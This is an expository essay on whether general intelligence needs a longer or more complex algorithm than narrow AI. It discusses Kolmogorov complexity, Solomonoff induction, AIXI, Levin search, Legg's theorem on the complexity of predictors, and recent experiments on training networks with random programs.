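# Does General Intelligence Need More Complex Algorithms than Narrow AI?

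## What "complexity" can mean, and how general differs from narrow

A narrow AI system performs well on one task or a set of closely related tasks, such as playing Go or predicting protein shapes. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether general intelligence needs a far more complex algorithm than narrow AI does.

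LibreTexts' *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to an online textbook on neural networks, describes two traditional answers. One is that a few principles could explain intelligence, as Newton's law of gravitation explained planets, comets and tides that had seemed to need separate explanations. The other, which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defended in the 1970s and 1980s, is that intelligence comes from many very different processes with no single principle behind them. Both answers leave open whether "complex" refers to a program's length, its running time or the size of its output. These measures can differ widely, since a ten-line program can run for a thousand years and produce an enormous amount of output.

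### Generality comes in degrees

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is a standard example of a narrow system. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a practical test for such systems. If the context or task changes a little, a human usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it works as well as it did.

Generality is a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI agents from G.0 (no ability in any domain) to G.5 (all human cognitive tasks). It puts AlphaGo at G.1 because AlphaGo masters a single game, and the 2022 chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3 because it handles several domains that require different abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores systems as a percentage, where 100% means matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated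 adult. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

Breadth is also separate from skill. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a definition in which generality describes which tasks an agent can solve, and capability describes how difficult those tasks can be. A child is more general than AlphaGo but would lose to it at Go. So if a general program is longer than a narrow one, the extra length may come from greater skill rather than greater breadth.

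Counting tasks can also mislead because, as *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out, a very large collection of narrow capabilities can nearly meet a definition based on breadth without having what the definition was meant to capture. The definition of general intelligence above therefore includes learning, which the AI researcher François Chollet makes central by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

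### Four measures of complexity

Most modern AI comes in two stages. A learning program takes in data and produces a trained system. In a neural network the trained system consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The transformer is the neural network design behind today's language models. At least four different quantities go by the name of complexity here:

- the description length of the learning program, meaning the bits needed to write its code down
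- the description length of the trained system
- the running cost, meaning the steps and memory the program uses, in training as well as afterwards
- the number of distinct mechanisms that do the work

Description length depends on how you write something down. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) counts about 163 million parameters in a transformer the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. If the network uses the same grid of 39 million parameters for input and output words, instead of storing two, the count falls to about 124 million.

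*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of thumb to estimate computation. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens (the word fragments that language models read) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running it takes about 2N per token. For the 124-million-parameter network, running takes roughly 250 million operations per token, and training on a billion tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁷. The code for the training loop could stay the same length if both N and D were a thousand times larger.

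The number of mechanisms is the hardest of the four to count. The essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* calls an intelligence "compact" if it is not a composite of many narrow problem-solvers, and distinguishes this from program length. Its example is AIXI, a theoretical agent whose definition fits in one formula but which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. The essay classes AIXI as short but not compact.

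The first three measures give different results for AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are both simple to describe, and that the system was trained without human games. Yet the training took thousands of hours on Google's AI chips and left megabytes of information in the network.

One also has to decide what counts as part of the system. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing a model together with its built-in tools. They concede that the intelligence credited to the model then depends, oddly, on its harness (the software around it), as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The same problem affects program length. A model that calls a calculator need not store any arithmetic, but one still has to count the calculator's code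 somewhere.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity removes most of the arbitrariness from description length. For an object x, written as a string of bits, it is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program, and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

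For any two programming languages, the values of K differ by at most a constant C that does not depend on x, because a program in one language can run in the other with an interpreter whose length is the same for every program. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) traces this invariance theorem to Kolmogorov's work of 1965. The constant can be large in practice, so saying that one algorithm is 500 bits longer than another means little without naming the language, but a gap between kilobytes and gigabytes would remain in any reasonable language.

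No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order of length, compute K for each, and print the first one whose K exceeds some threshold. The second program consists of the first plus a few lines and the threshold. Because even a huge threshold takes few digits to write, it can be set above the second program's own length. The second program would then print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

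Kolmogorov complexity can still be approximated from above. As Hutter (2003) notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, one can keep finding shorter programs without ever being sure that the search is over. The size of a codebase or a model file is therefore an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity, give or take the constant. Lower bounds are harder to establish. A theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin implies that any given formal system has a limit above which nobody can prove that a particular string's complexity lies, and Finzi and colleagues put that limit at often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. The human mind or a language model may be irreducibly complex in this sense, but nobody can expect to prove it of a specific mind or model.

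### How complex a trained system can be

Let A be a learning program, D its data and s its random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. The trained system T is whatever A produces from D and s. Then

K(T) ≤ K(A) + K(D) + K(s) + c

for some constant c. To see why, take the shortest programs for A, D and s and write them one after another. Put a short instruction in front: unpack all three, run A on the other two, print the result. That whole string is a program for T, and the instruction has the same length for every system. The inequality is a case of a general rule that Hutter lists among the basic properties of K, namely that computing something from x adds no information beyond that of the computation itself. If the hardware introduces chance of its own, those random bits count as part of the seed.

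A short learning program can therefore produce a very complex trained system if the complexity comes from the data. The size of a finished language model is poor evidence of how long its learning program had to be. It may also be poor evidence of the model's own complexity. Finzi and colleagues warn that counting the raw stored parameters can greatly overestimate the information in them, especially for large models trained on relatively little data.

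AlphaZero trained without outside data, so the Kolmogorov complexity of its network is at most that of a small program, the rules of the game, a seed and a constant. Finzi and colleagues think a measure is flawed if it implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, and they attribute the flaw to the unlimited computing time that Kolmogorov complexity allows. "Run AlphaZero" is a short description of the network, but it is useless to someone without the chips to run it. They propose a time-limited measure called epiplexity. It considers only programs that finish within a set time and takes the length of the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and whatever the program leaves unpredicted.

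They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that update according to a small fixed rule, by training language models to predict the result of 48 updates. The rules were nearly identical in size, but the results differed widely. The model quickly learned everything there was to learn from rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 it kept improving with more computing and learned far more structure. So when a learner has limited time, the length of the program that generates the data does not determine how much the trained system must store. K is the right measure for deciding whether a short program for general intelligence exists, but something like epiplexity looks better for measuring how much a working system must store to answer in reasonable time.

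### An addition table and an addition rule

A program can add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 by looking up the answer in a table of every sum. The table has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. At 8 bits per entry, enough for any number up to 255, it takes 80,000 bits.

The other solution is the method children learn at school: "From the right, add each pair of digits plus any carry; write the units digit, carry the tens digit; repeat to the left until nothing remains." These instructions take about 140 characters, or 1,100 bits at 8 bits per character. They rely on the 100 sums of single digits, which add another 800 bits. The total is under 2,000 bits, about a fortieth of the table's size, though this assumes a machine that can read English (the language constant again). The rule also works for numbers of any length, while a table for ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ entries.

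So the more general algorithm can be shorter, but it isn't always. For someone who only ever adds single digits, the 800-bit table alone is shorter than the table plus the rule. The general algorithm becomes shorter once listing the extra cases would take more bits than stating what they have in common. The big table takes 80,000 bits only because it is encoded inefficiently. Its Kolmogorov complexity is low, since a short program could print it by applying the rule to every pair in a loop.

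The rule takes more computation than the table. For 82 + 78, the table needs one look-up, while the rule needs two rounds of column addition. A University of Illinois course exercise trains a tiny language model in both styles. In one, the model is given 82 + 78 and has to output 160 immediately. In the other, it first writes that 2 + 8 makes 10, carry 1, and that 8 + 7 + 1 makes 16, carry 1, and then outputs 160. Researchers call these written intermediate steps a chain of thought.

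The same example shows the difference between three abilities. Pattern recognition is answering from resemblance to stored cases. Someone who has memorised the table recognises 82 + 78 and recalls 160, but has no entry for 482 + 78. Abstraction is identifying what the cases share, which here is that a column works the same way whatever its digits or position. Reasoning is applying the rule to a new case step by step, with each step using the previous result. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction within reasoning between induction, which discovers the rule behind a phenomenon, and deduction, which draws guaranteed conclusions from premises.

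A neural network's parameter count is an incomplete measure of its complexity because it covers only the adjustable numbers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It began when he gave the same prompt to two AI coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code returned a network with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex returned one with 1,644. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an AI research agent that got down to five parameters, with all 10,010 test sums correct. In a network that small, much of the rule for addition is in the design, which also takes bits to describe. The contest separates trained networks from hand-coded ones, because hand-coded parameters show that a design can represent addition but not that training would find a way to do it.

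A network can use several mechanisms to carry out what is a single rule on paper. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* examined a small transformer and found that, when adding numbers, it processes each digit in a separate stream and uses different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits of the answer.

### Three claims to test

With the measures apart, the dispute breaks up into three claims.

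1. General intelligence needs a much longer learning program than a narrow system does. This is the natural reading of Minsky's position, if each of his many processes needs code of its own.

2. The learning program can stay short. General systems then differ from narrow ones in running cost, in the data they need and perhaps in how much the trained system stores.

3. There is no single general algorithm to measure, only specialised ones and combinations of them.

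Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue for a version of the claim that no general algorithm exists. Humans, they write, are good at what they evolved to do and blind to the rest. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. A learner needs inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for some explanations of its data over others. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never get enough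 of any of these.

They are probably right about real brains, but their target is more demanding than general intelligence as defined above, which requires handling a wide range of tasks but not all of them. The need for inductive bias also does not settle the question of length, because a bias can be short to state. For example, Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction, turns the bias "prefer the simplest explanation" into exact probabilities.

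*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes a different version, in which a general intelligence is an ensemble that selects, generates and combines narrow problem-solvers. The length of such a program depends on how it gets those problem-solvers. If a short algorithm can generate whichever one a new task needs, the ensemble is a short learning program. If someone has to write one in advance for each domain, the program grows with every domain, and the ensemble view then implies that general intelligence needs a long program.

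## Theory: general learners that are short to write down but too slow to run

The strongest support for the claim that a general learner can have a short program comes from mathematics. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that takes a few lines to define and learns to predict any data a computer program could have produced. Marcus Hutter later extended it from predicting to acting. The exact versions cannot run on any computer, and those that can run are too slow for all but tiny problems.

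### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit of a sequence. It applies to most learning problems, because one can write them as sequences, for instance as questions each followed by its answer. The method has three steps.

1. Consider every program for a fixed universal computer, and keep those whose output starts with the data seen so far.
2. Give each remaining program p a weight of 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight.
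3. Add up the weights of the programs that print 0 next, do the same for those that print 1, and use the two shares as probabilities.

In symbols, for data x and a possible next bit b:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p whose output starts with x

P(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x)

A program of n bits has weight 2^(−n), which is the probability of getting that program by feeding the computer coin flips.

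Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only four programs exist, with made-up lengths:

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | none (the second bit ruled it out) |
| Repeat 01 forever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 |
| Print 01 three times, then 1 forever | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 1 |
| Print 01 three times, then 001 forever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 0 |

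In units of 1/16,384, the three surviving programs have weights of 16, 2 and 1. The method therefore predicts 0 with probability 17/19, or 89%. If the next bit is 0, "repeat 01 forever" holds 16/17 of the remaining weight. If it is 1, only the 13-bit program survives, and the method relies on it completely.

Solomonoff proved that the method's total error is finite. Let μ be the true source of the data, which may involve chance, and K(μ) the length of the shortest program for it. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, give the bound as

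Σ E[(M's probability − μ's probability)²] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

where the sum runs over both possible bits at every step, forever, and E is the average over the data that μ might produce. For a source of 1,000 bits, the total never exceeds 693. Spread over a million predictions, that is less than 0.0007 each.

If the source is a deterministic program of N bits, the weighted vote is wrong at most N times. The weights initially sum to at most 1. Each time the vote is wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong bit held at least half of the total weight, and they all drop out. The true program always keeps its weight of 2^(−N), so the total can halve at most N times.

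A related result limits how much a narrow predictor can outperform the general one. Suppose a predictor's loss is log₂(1/p) bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability p. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows that the total loss of a weighted mixture of predictors never exceeds that of a member with starting weight w by more than log₂(1/w) bits, because the mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the member gives it. If the general predictor is a mixture that gives starting weight 2^(−L) to a narrow predictor that takes L bits to write down, the narrow predictor's total loss can therefore be at most L bits lower, however long the data.

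### From prediction to action

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, chooses actions and receives an observation and a reward after each. It uses Solomonoff's weights to predict what each plan would lead to, and picks the action that starts the best plan. At step k, with a last step m, the rule is

aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ

ξ = Σ 2^(−|q|), over all programs q that answer the actions a₁ … aₘ with the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ

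Each "max" picks an action, and the Σ after it sums over the observations and rewards that could follow. The factor ξ gives more weight to futures produced by short programs that also reproduce everything the agent has seen so far. Nothing in the formula refers to chess, language or any other domain.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence itself. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, quotes their informal version, which is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version scores an agent π as

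Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ

where V is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in environment μ. AIXI gets the highest possible score more or less by construction. A narrow system does badly because it collects reward in few environments. The weights also produce an odd result: if playing Go against a given opponent takes 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play there adds at most 2^(−1,000) to the score. The measure mostly rewards competence in a great many very simple worlds.

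### Levin search and AIXI-tl

Neither Solomonoff induction nor AIXI is a program. Computing M exactly would require knowing which programs will run forever without printing another bit, which no program can decide in every case. Both have variants that can run, however.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a search for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs side by side and gives each program p a share 2^(−|p|) of the computing time. If some program p finds a solution in t steps, the whole search finishes in about 2^|p| × t steps. Franz gives the matching measure of complexity, which charges for time as well as length:

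Kt(x) = min { |p| + log t : U(p) = x in t steps }

Levin search for x therefore takes about 2^Kt(x) steps. No other method can be faster by more than a constant factor, but that factor is 2 to the power of the other method's length.

AIXI-tl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. It considers only candidate agents of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision, and it accepts those that have a proof, within a set length, that they never overestimate their own future reward. At each step it runs all the accepted candidates and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter showed that it does at least as well as any accepted candidate. Each decision takes about t × 2^l steps, and finding the proofs beforehand takes time exponential in their length.

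A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of a leading supercomputer, would need 40,000 years to run every 100-bit program for a single step. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ such programs, each only as long as a dozen typed characters. The school rule for addition, with its table of single-digit sums, came to about 1,900 bits, and there are about 10⁵⁷² programs of that length. Faster hardware hardly helps, because doubling the speed allows programs just one bit longer to be run in the same time.

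### What the short definition establishes

Levin search and AIXI-tl matter more to the dispute than AIXI does, because they are actual programs. Each needs an interpreter for some universal language, a loop, a checking procedure and a few numbers. The interpreter can be tiny. For example, Grau-Moya and colleagues use a language with seven instructions. So generality alone does not require a long learning program. Someone who thinks that general intelligence needs a long one has to argue that it needs one to run at a realistic speed, which none of these theorems proves or disproves.

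One weakness in the inference is that no computable predictor has the guarantee that makes Solomonoff induction universal. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A short program can produce this sequence by running the predictor and doing the opposite, yet the predictor never learns it. One can approximate Solomonoff induction by running more programs for longer, but one can't know how close the current answer is, and any fixed rule for when to stop gives another computable predictor to which the same argument applies. Solomonoff induction is therefore short to write down partly because it doesn't have to be computable. Legg proved that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence up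 to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

The choice of universal computer is another weakness. AlphaGo would be a few bits long on a computer with a built-in instruction to run it. Sterkenburg points out that the probabilities two computers give to the same sequence can differ by any factor, and that for any computable method one can pick a computer on which it counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate why some such choice is unavoidable. A function on the numbers 0 to 18 takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it returns its input, so it takes 0 to 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), counted modulo 19, fits the data just as well and takes 0 to 9. In all, 19¹⁶ functions fit, split evenly between the possible outputs for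 0, so only an inductive bias can favour one output.

Ebtekar and colleagues defend the approach by measuring a program's length relative to everything the learner can already access, rather than in absolute terms. Someone who has memorised *Hamlet* can describe the play with the phrase "Text of Hamlet", while anyone else may need the full text. They prove that another predictor can beat this version of the method only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. This seems a good answer to the objection that the method is arbitrary, but it means the learner can be short because a large store of background information sits outside it. That store has to count towards the learner's complexity, just as a calculator's code does when a model calls it.

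The choice of computer matters less if the question is only whether any short general learner exists. A plain language with seven instructions has little room for a built-in Go player. But the error bound can then be very large. If the shortest program for realistic human conversation takes 100 million bits in that language, the bound allows a total squared error of 69 million before the learner has to be any good at conversation.

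Critics also doubt that a search through all programs counts as a general algorithm, since the program it finds for each task may be narrow. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* excludes such searches by requiring efficiency, on the grounds that even random search eventually solves any problem with finitely many candidate answers. This criticism concerns mechanisms and speed, so Levin search is still a short program.

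Practical approximations have tended to be narrower. Hutter and colleagues built one called Monte-Carlo AIXI, which learned Pac-Man, noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and several mazes without task-specific programming. To make it fast enough, they restricted its predictions to patterns that depend on a limited number of recent bits. Franz, who is otherwise enthusiastic about AIXI, calls this a return to narrow AI methods and doubts that it would extend much further.

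### Networks trained on random programs

A neural network can approximate the ideal differently, by doing the heavy computation once, during training. Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs and trained networks to predict their output. The best possible predictor of that output is the Solomonoff mixture, restricted to programs that finish within the limits set. A network that came close to this predictor would have learned to do in one quick pass what Levin search does by brute force.

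Their programs could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a loose estimate of how well Solomonoff induction would do. The transformers also improved slightly on 15 algorithmic tasks they had not trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In a separate test on simpler random sources, for which researchers know the optimal predictor, the largest transformer matched it. But the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, which is a poor sign for a method meant to be universal. The networks also did worse on sequences produced by longer programs.

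Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, moved the idea towards real data. He replaced the random programs with small neural networks with random parameters, and repeatedly fed their output into new random networks to build up more structure. A transformer trained only on this output predicted six simple datasets better than chance, and larger models did better. The pre-training also made further training on real data faster. Bloem argues that the "no free lunch" theorems do not rule this out, because the method assumes that some computation produced the data, an assumption broad enough to cover almost any data one might want to analyse.

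Drawing programs at random is wasteful, though. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) drew 164 million random programs and searched them for familiar mathematical sequences. It found arithmetic sequences, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but no geometric sequences or Fibonacci numbers. One program that prints the geometric sequence 1, 3, 9, 27 has only six instructions. Each step is drawn from 18 instructions and an end marker, so a random draw produces that exact program about once in 890 million tries.

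They therefore trained a second network to write the programs. It earned a reward when a program's output would push the predicting network further in the direction it had recently been learning. Output the predictor had already mastered earned little, as did pure noise. Geometric sequences appeared by round 256 of training and Fibonacci numbers by round 512, while drawing programs at random would take more than 53,000 rounds on average. Although the predictor never trained on natural data, it got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music as computing increased. It improved much more slowly when the programs were drawn at random.

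The same experiment compared the self-generated programs, a general source of training data, with artificial grammars, a more specialised source suited to language. Networks trained on the grammars did better on text and code, while those trained on the programs did better on images, music and speech. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that computing alone can supply structure that many kinds of data share, but that facts about a particular world have to come from that world. This fits the idea that a short learning program gets most of its complexity from data. But the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it remains open whether the pattern holds at the size of a modern language model.

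*PRECOCIAL* (2026) went further by having a language model rewrite the program that generates the training data and keeping the versions that helped most. A network trained first on the resulting data needed 9 to 33% fewer steps of later training to match one trained first on hand-designed data. The method is useful, but it is weaker evidence for a short general learner because the language model already has a vast amount of knowledge.

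A network that comes close to the ideal may still lack its guarantees. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, suppose that a network's total prediction loss exceeds that of the ideal mixture by η bits on average. The extra squared error, averaged over environments by their weights, is at most proportional to η, but in a single environment μ it can reach the order of η × 2^K(μ). If η is a thousandth of a bit and K(μ) is only 30 bits, this is about a million. The error can be this large because a network can predict terribly in situations to which the mixture assigns very low probability, with almost no effect on its training loss. Yet in some particular environment those situations are certain to occur. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything universal.

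### Compression as a test of intelligence

Prediction and compression are essentially the same task. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, stores a symbol to which a predictor gave probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits, so better predictors produce smaller files. A symbol predicted with 90% confidence takes about 0.15 bits, while a coin flip takes one. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) traces the view that compression and intelligence are equivalent to this link, since Solomonoff induction is both the ideal predictor and the best possible compressor.

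Hutter turned the idea into the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia as far as possible with limited computing. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the leading entry uses an ensemble of neural networks that predicts the text bit by bit. The prize counts the decompression program as part of the compressed file, so a language model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would add 140 gigabytes, far more than the uncompressed text. Another leading text compressor, NNCP, avoids this problem by training its network while it compresses the text. The decompressor repeats the same training as it restores the text, so the file must contain the learning program but not the trained parameters.

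Researchers disagree about whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) holds that they do. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects that view and argues that training a network to predict well does not by itself determine what it will learn, since many of the assumptions come from the design and the training data. In the experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues, for example, the preference for short programs came from the program generator. Sterkenburg's point about the choice of computer makes it even less informative to call a model an approximation to Solomonoff induction, because any working predictor can qualify.

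A more useful test is whether models find short rules. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) asked language models for formulas and Python scripts that reproduce number sequences. As the sequences became more complex, the models' answers grew longer and often just printed the sequence, which compresses nothing. Among three models built for forecasting time series, the best predicted the last bit of sequences with a hidden recursive rule 70% of the time, and the other two barely reached 50%, the rate for guessing. The language models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The test also ranks sequences by the researchers' own estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, which they calculate by running a very large number of small programs. This works for short sequences, but the search again takes exponentially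 more time as the rules get longer.

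## Theory: the proof that a powerful predictor cannot be simple

Solomonoff induction is short to write down, but no computer can run it exactly. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a computable method could be nearly as general and just as short. He proved, as mentioned in the previous section, that a computable predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. This is the best mathematical argument that generality requires a long program, and the proof takes only a few lines.

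A computable predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits, always halts, and outputs a guess for the next bit. It learns an infinite sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on, however many mistakes it makes before then. Its time, memory and data are unlimited. The complexity K of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

Some very simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns a sequence of a million coin flips followed by endless zeros. It makes about half a million mistakes and then no more. The theorem therefore concerns predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity, rather than just a few complex ones.

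### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Take any predictor p, ask it for a guess, write down the opposite bit, and repeat. The result is a sequence on which p is always wrong. Suppose p guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie:

| Sequence so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 101010…, about as simple as a sequence can be. Yet the majority rule works well on some data. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) proves that in the long run no computable predictor beats the majority rule at guessing the flips of a coin with an unknown bias.

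A slightly better rule guesses that the latest bit will be followed by whatever followed it last time, or by 0 if that bit has not appeared before. This rule learns 101010… after a few bits. But if every bit is the opposite of the rule's guess, the sequence is 110110011001100…, which repeats 1100 after the first three bits.

The theorem follows from comparing lengths. A program that prints the opposite sequence ω needs a copy of p and a loop that runs p, flips the guess and adds it to the sequence. The loop has the same length c for every predictor, so

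K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

Now suppose p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It does not learn ω, so K(ω) must be greater than n, and therefore

K(p) > n − c

A predictor can't avoid this by giving probabilities, because the loop then writes down whichever bit gets the lower probability. Leshem shows that the predictor's expected error on the resulting sequence is at least 1/3 at every step, even though another computable predictor gets the whole sequence right. Legg also extends his theorem to agents that act to earn rewards, because they have to predict the rewards.

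Putnam's argument uses the same construction but does not consider program lengths. Solomonoff induction has a short definition, but this does not contradict either result. The construction has to compute the predictor's guess before it can output the opposite bit. A computer can only approximate Solomonoff's probabilities, so no program can reliably determine which bit is less probable.

### A predictor that is just complex enough

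The bound is almost exact. Legg describes a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and looks for one whose output matches the data. As with Solomonoff induction, the difficulty is that no program can always tell which of these programs will stop printing.

The predictor solves this with a built-in number h, the number of programs that print forever. In each round it waits until h programs have printed enough bits, then predicts the next bit using one that matches the data so far. Suppose six programs are short enough and four of them print forever. The predictor waits until four have printed enough bits and ignores the other two. In early rounds, one of those four may be a program that later stops, but this can cause only finitely many mistakes.

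There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so h takes at most n + 1 bits to write. About 2 log₂(n + 1) more bits mark where h ends. For n = 1,000, the total is about 1,021 bits plus a constant, while the lower bound is 1,000 bits minus a constant.

Nearly all of this predictor's length is therefore a single number, which it could not learn by observing a sequence, however long. Minsky expected complexity to come from many different processes, but this predictor uses only one. The theorem is therefore evidence that a powerful predictor needs a long program, but not that it needs many mechanisms.

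The required length is also modest. A thousand bits is 125 characters of text. If human conversation takes a program of 100 million bits, as in the previous section's example, a predictor that learns everything up to that complexity needs about 12.5 megabytes.

### What nobody can prove about powerful predictors

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. Legg found that some statements of the form "predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n" are true but unprovable in this way.

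Suppose someone could prove such a statement for a very large n. A short program could then search all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes a statement of this form for that n, and print the predictor in it. The program consists of the rules of the formal system, a search loop and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits. But the predictor it prints has a complexity of at least about n. For large enough n, the program is too short to print any such predictor, so the proof cannot exist. The limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language.

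Legg concludes that at some point the development of very general predictors has to become mainly experimental. This fairly describes how researchers build language models, but the theorem rules out only one very strong kind of guarantee, which covers every sequence up to a given complexity, including those that take extremely long to compute. If the guarantee excludes those slow sequences, both the predictor and the proof can be short.

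### What changes with a time limit

Suppose every sequence of interest has a program that, from some point on, prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps. Legg gives one fixed predictor that learns all these sequences, however complex they are. After seeing n bits, the predictor works as follows.

1. Run every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps.
2. Keep the programs that have printed at least n + 1 bits and whose first n bits match the data.
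3. Guess the next bit printed by the shortest of these, using alphabetical order to settle ties. If none is left, guess 1.

Let q be the first program in that order that prints the sequence within the time limit. Once n is large enough, q always passes step 2. Only finitely many programs come before it, and each prints a wrong bit at some point, stops printing, or prints the right sequence, in which case following it causes no mistakes. The predictor therefore eventually stops making mistakes. It doesn't need the number h, because the time limit determines when to give up on a slow program, and its length is a constant.

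The opposite sequence for this predictor still has a short program, but that program has to run the predictor, which takes longer than the limit allows. The same holds for other time limits. A predictor that learns everything computable within the limit doesn't need a long program, but it must itself use roughly that much time or more.

This particular predictor needs an enormous amount of computation. After 20 bits, it runs about two million programs for two million steps each. After 50 bits, it needs 5 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take 160,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second.

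The lower bound requires much less. If the nth bit of every sequence takes at most n² steps, the predictor has to use only a little more than n² steps in total by round n. A predictor that tries only the first n programs in round n comes fairly close, at about n³ steps. But it wouldn't try a 50-bit program until it had seen about 10¹⁵ bits of data. Legg's definition of learning permits such delays because it allows any finite number of mistakes.

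Leshem's predictor makes a similar trade-off. On any sequence, its long-run average error is no higher than that of any primitive recursive predictor. Primitive recursive programs fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts, so they always halt. Leshem's predictor goes through a list of these predictors and adds one to a weighted vote each time the amount of data roughly doubles. It makes at most about 2^e more errors than predictor number e on the list, plus a term that grows with the square root of the amount of data. For predictor number 30, 2^e is about a billion. The opposite-sequence argument shows that the combined predictor cannot itself be primitive recursive. The construction also works for any fixed computable limit on time or memory.

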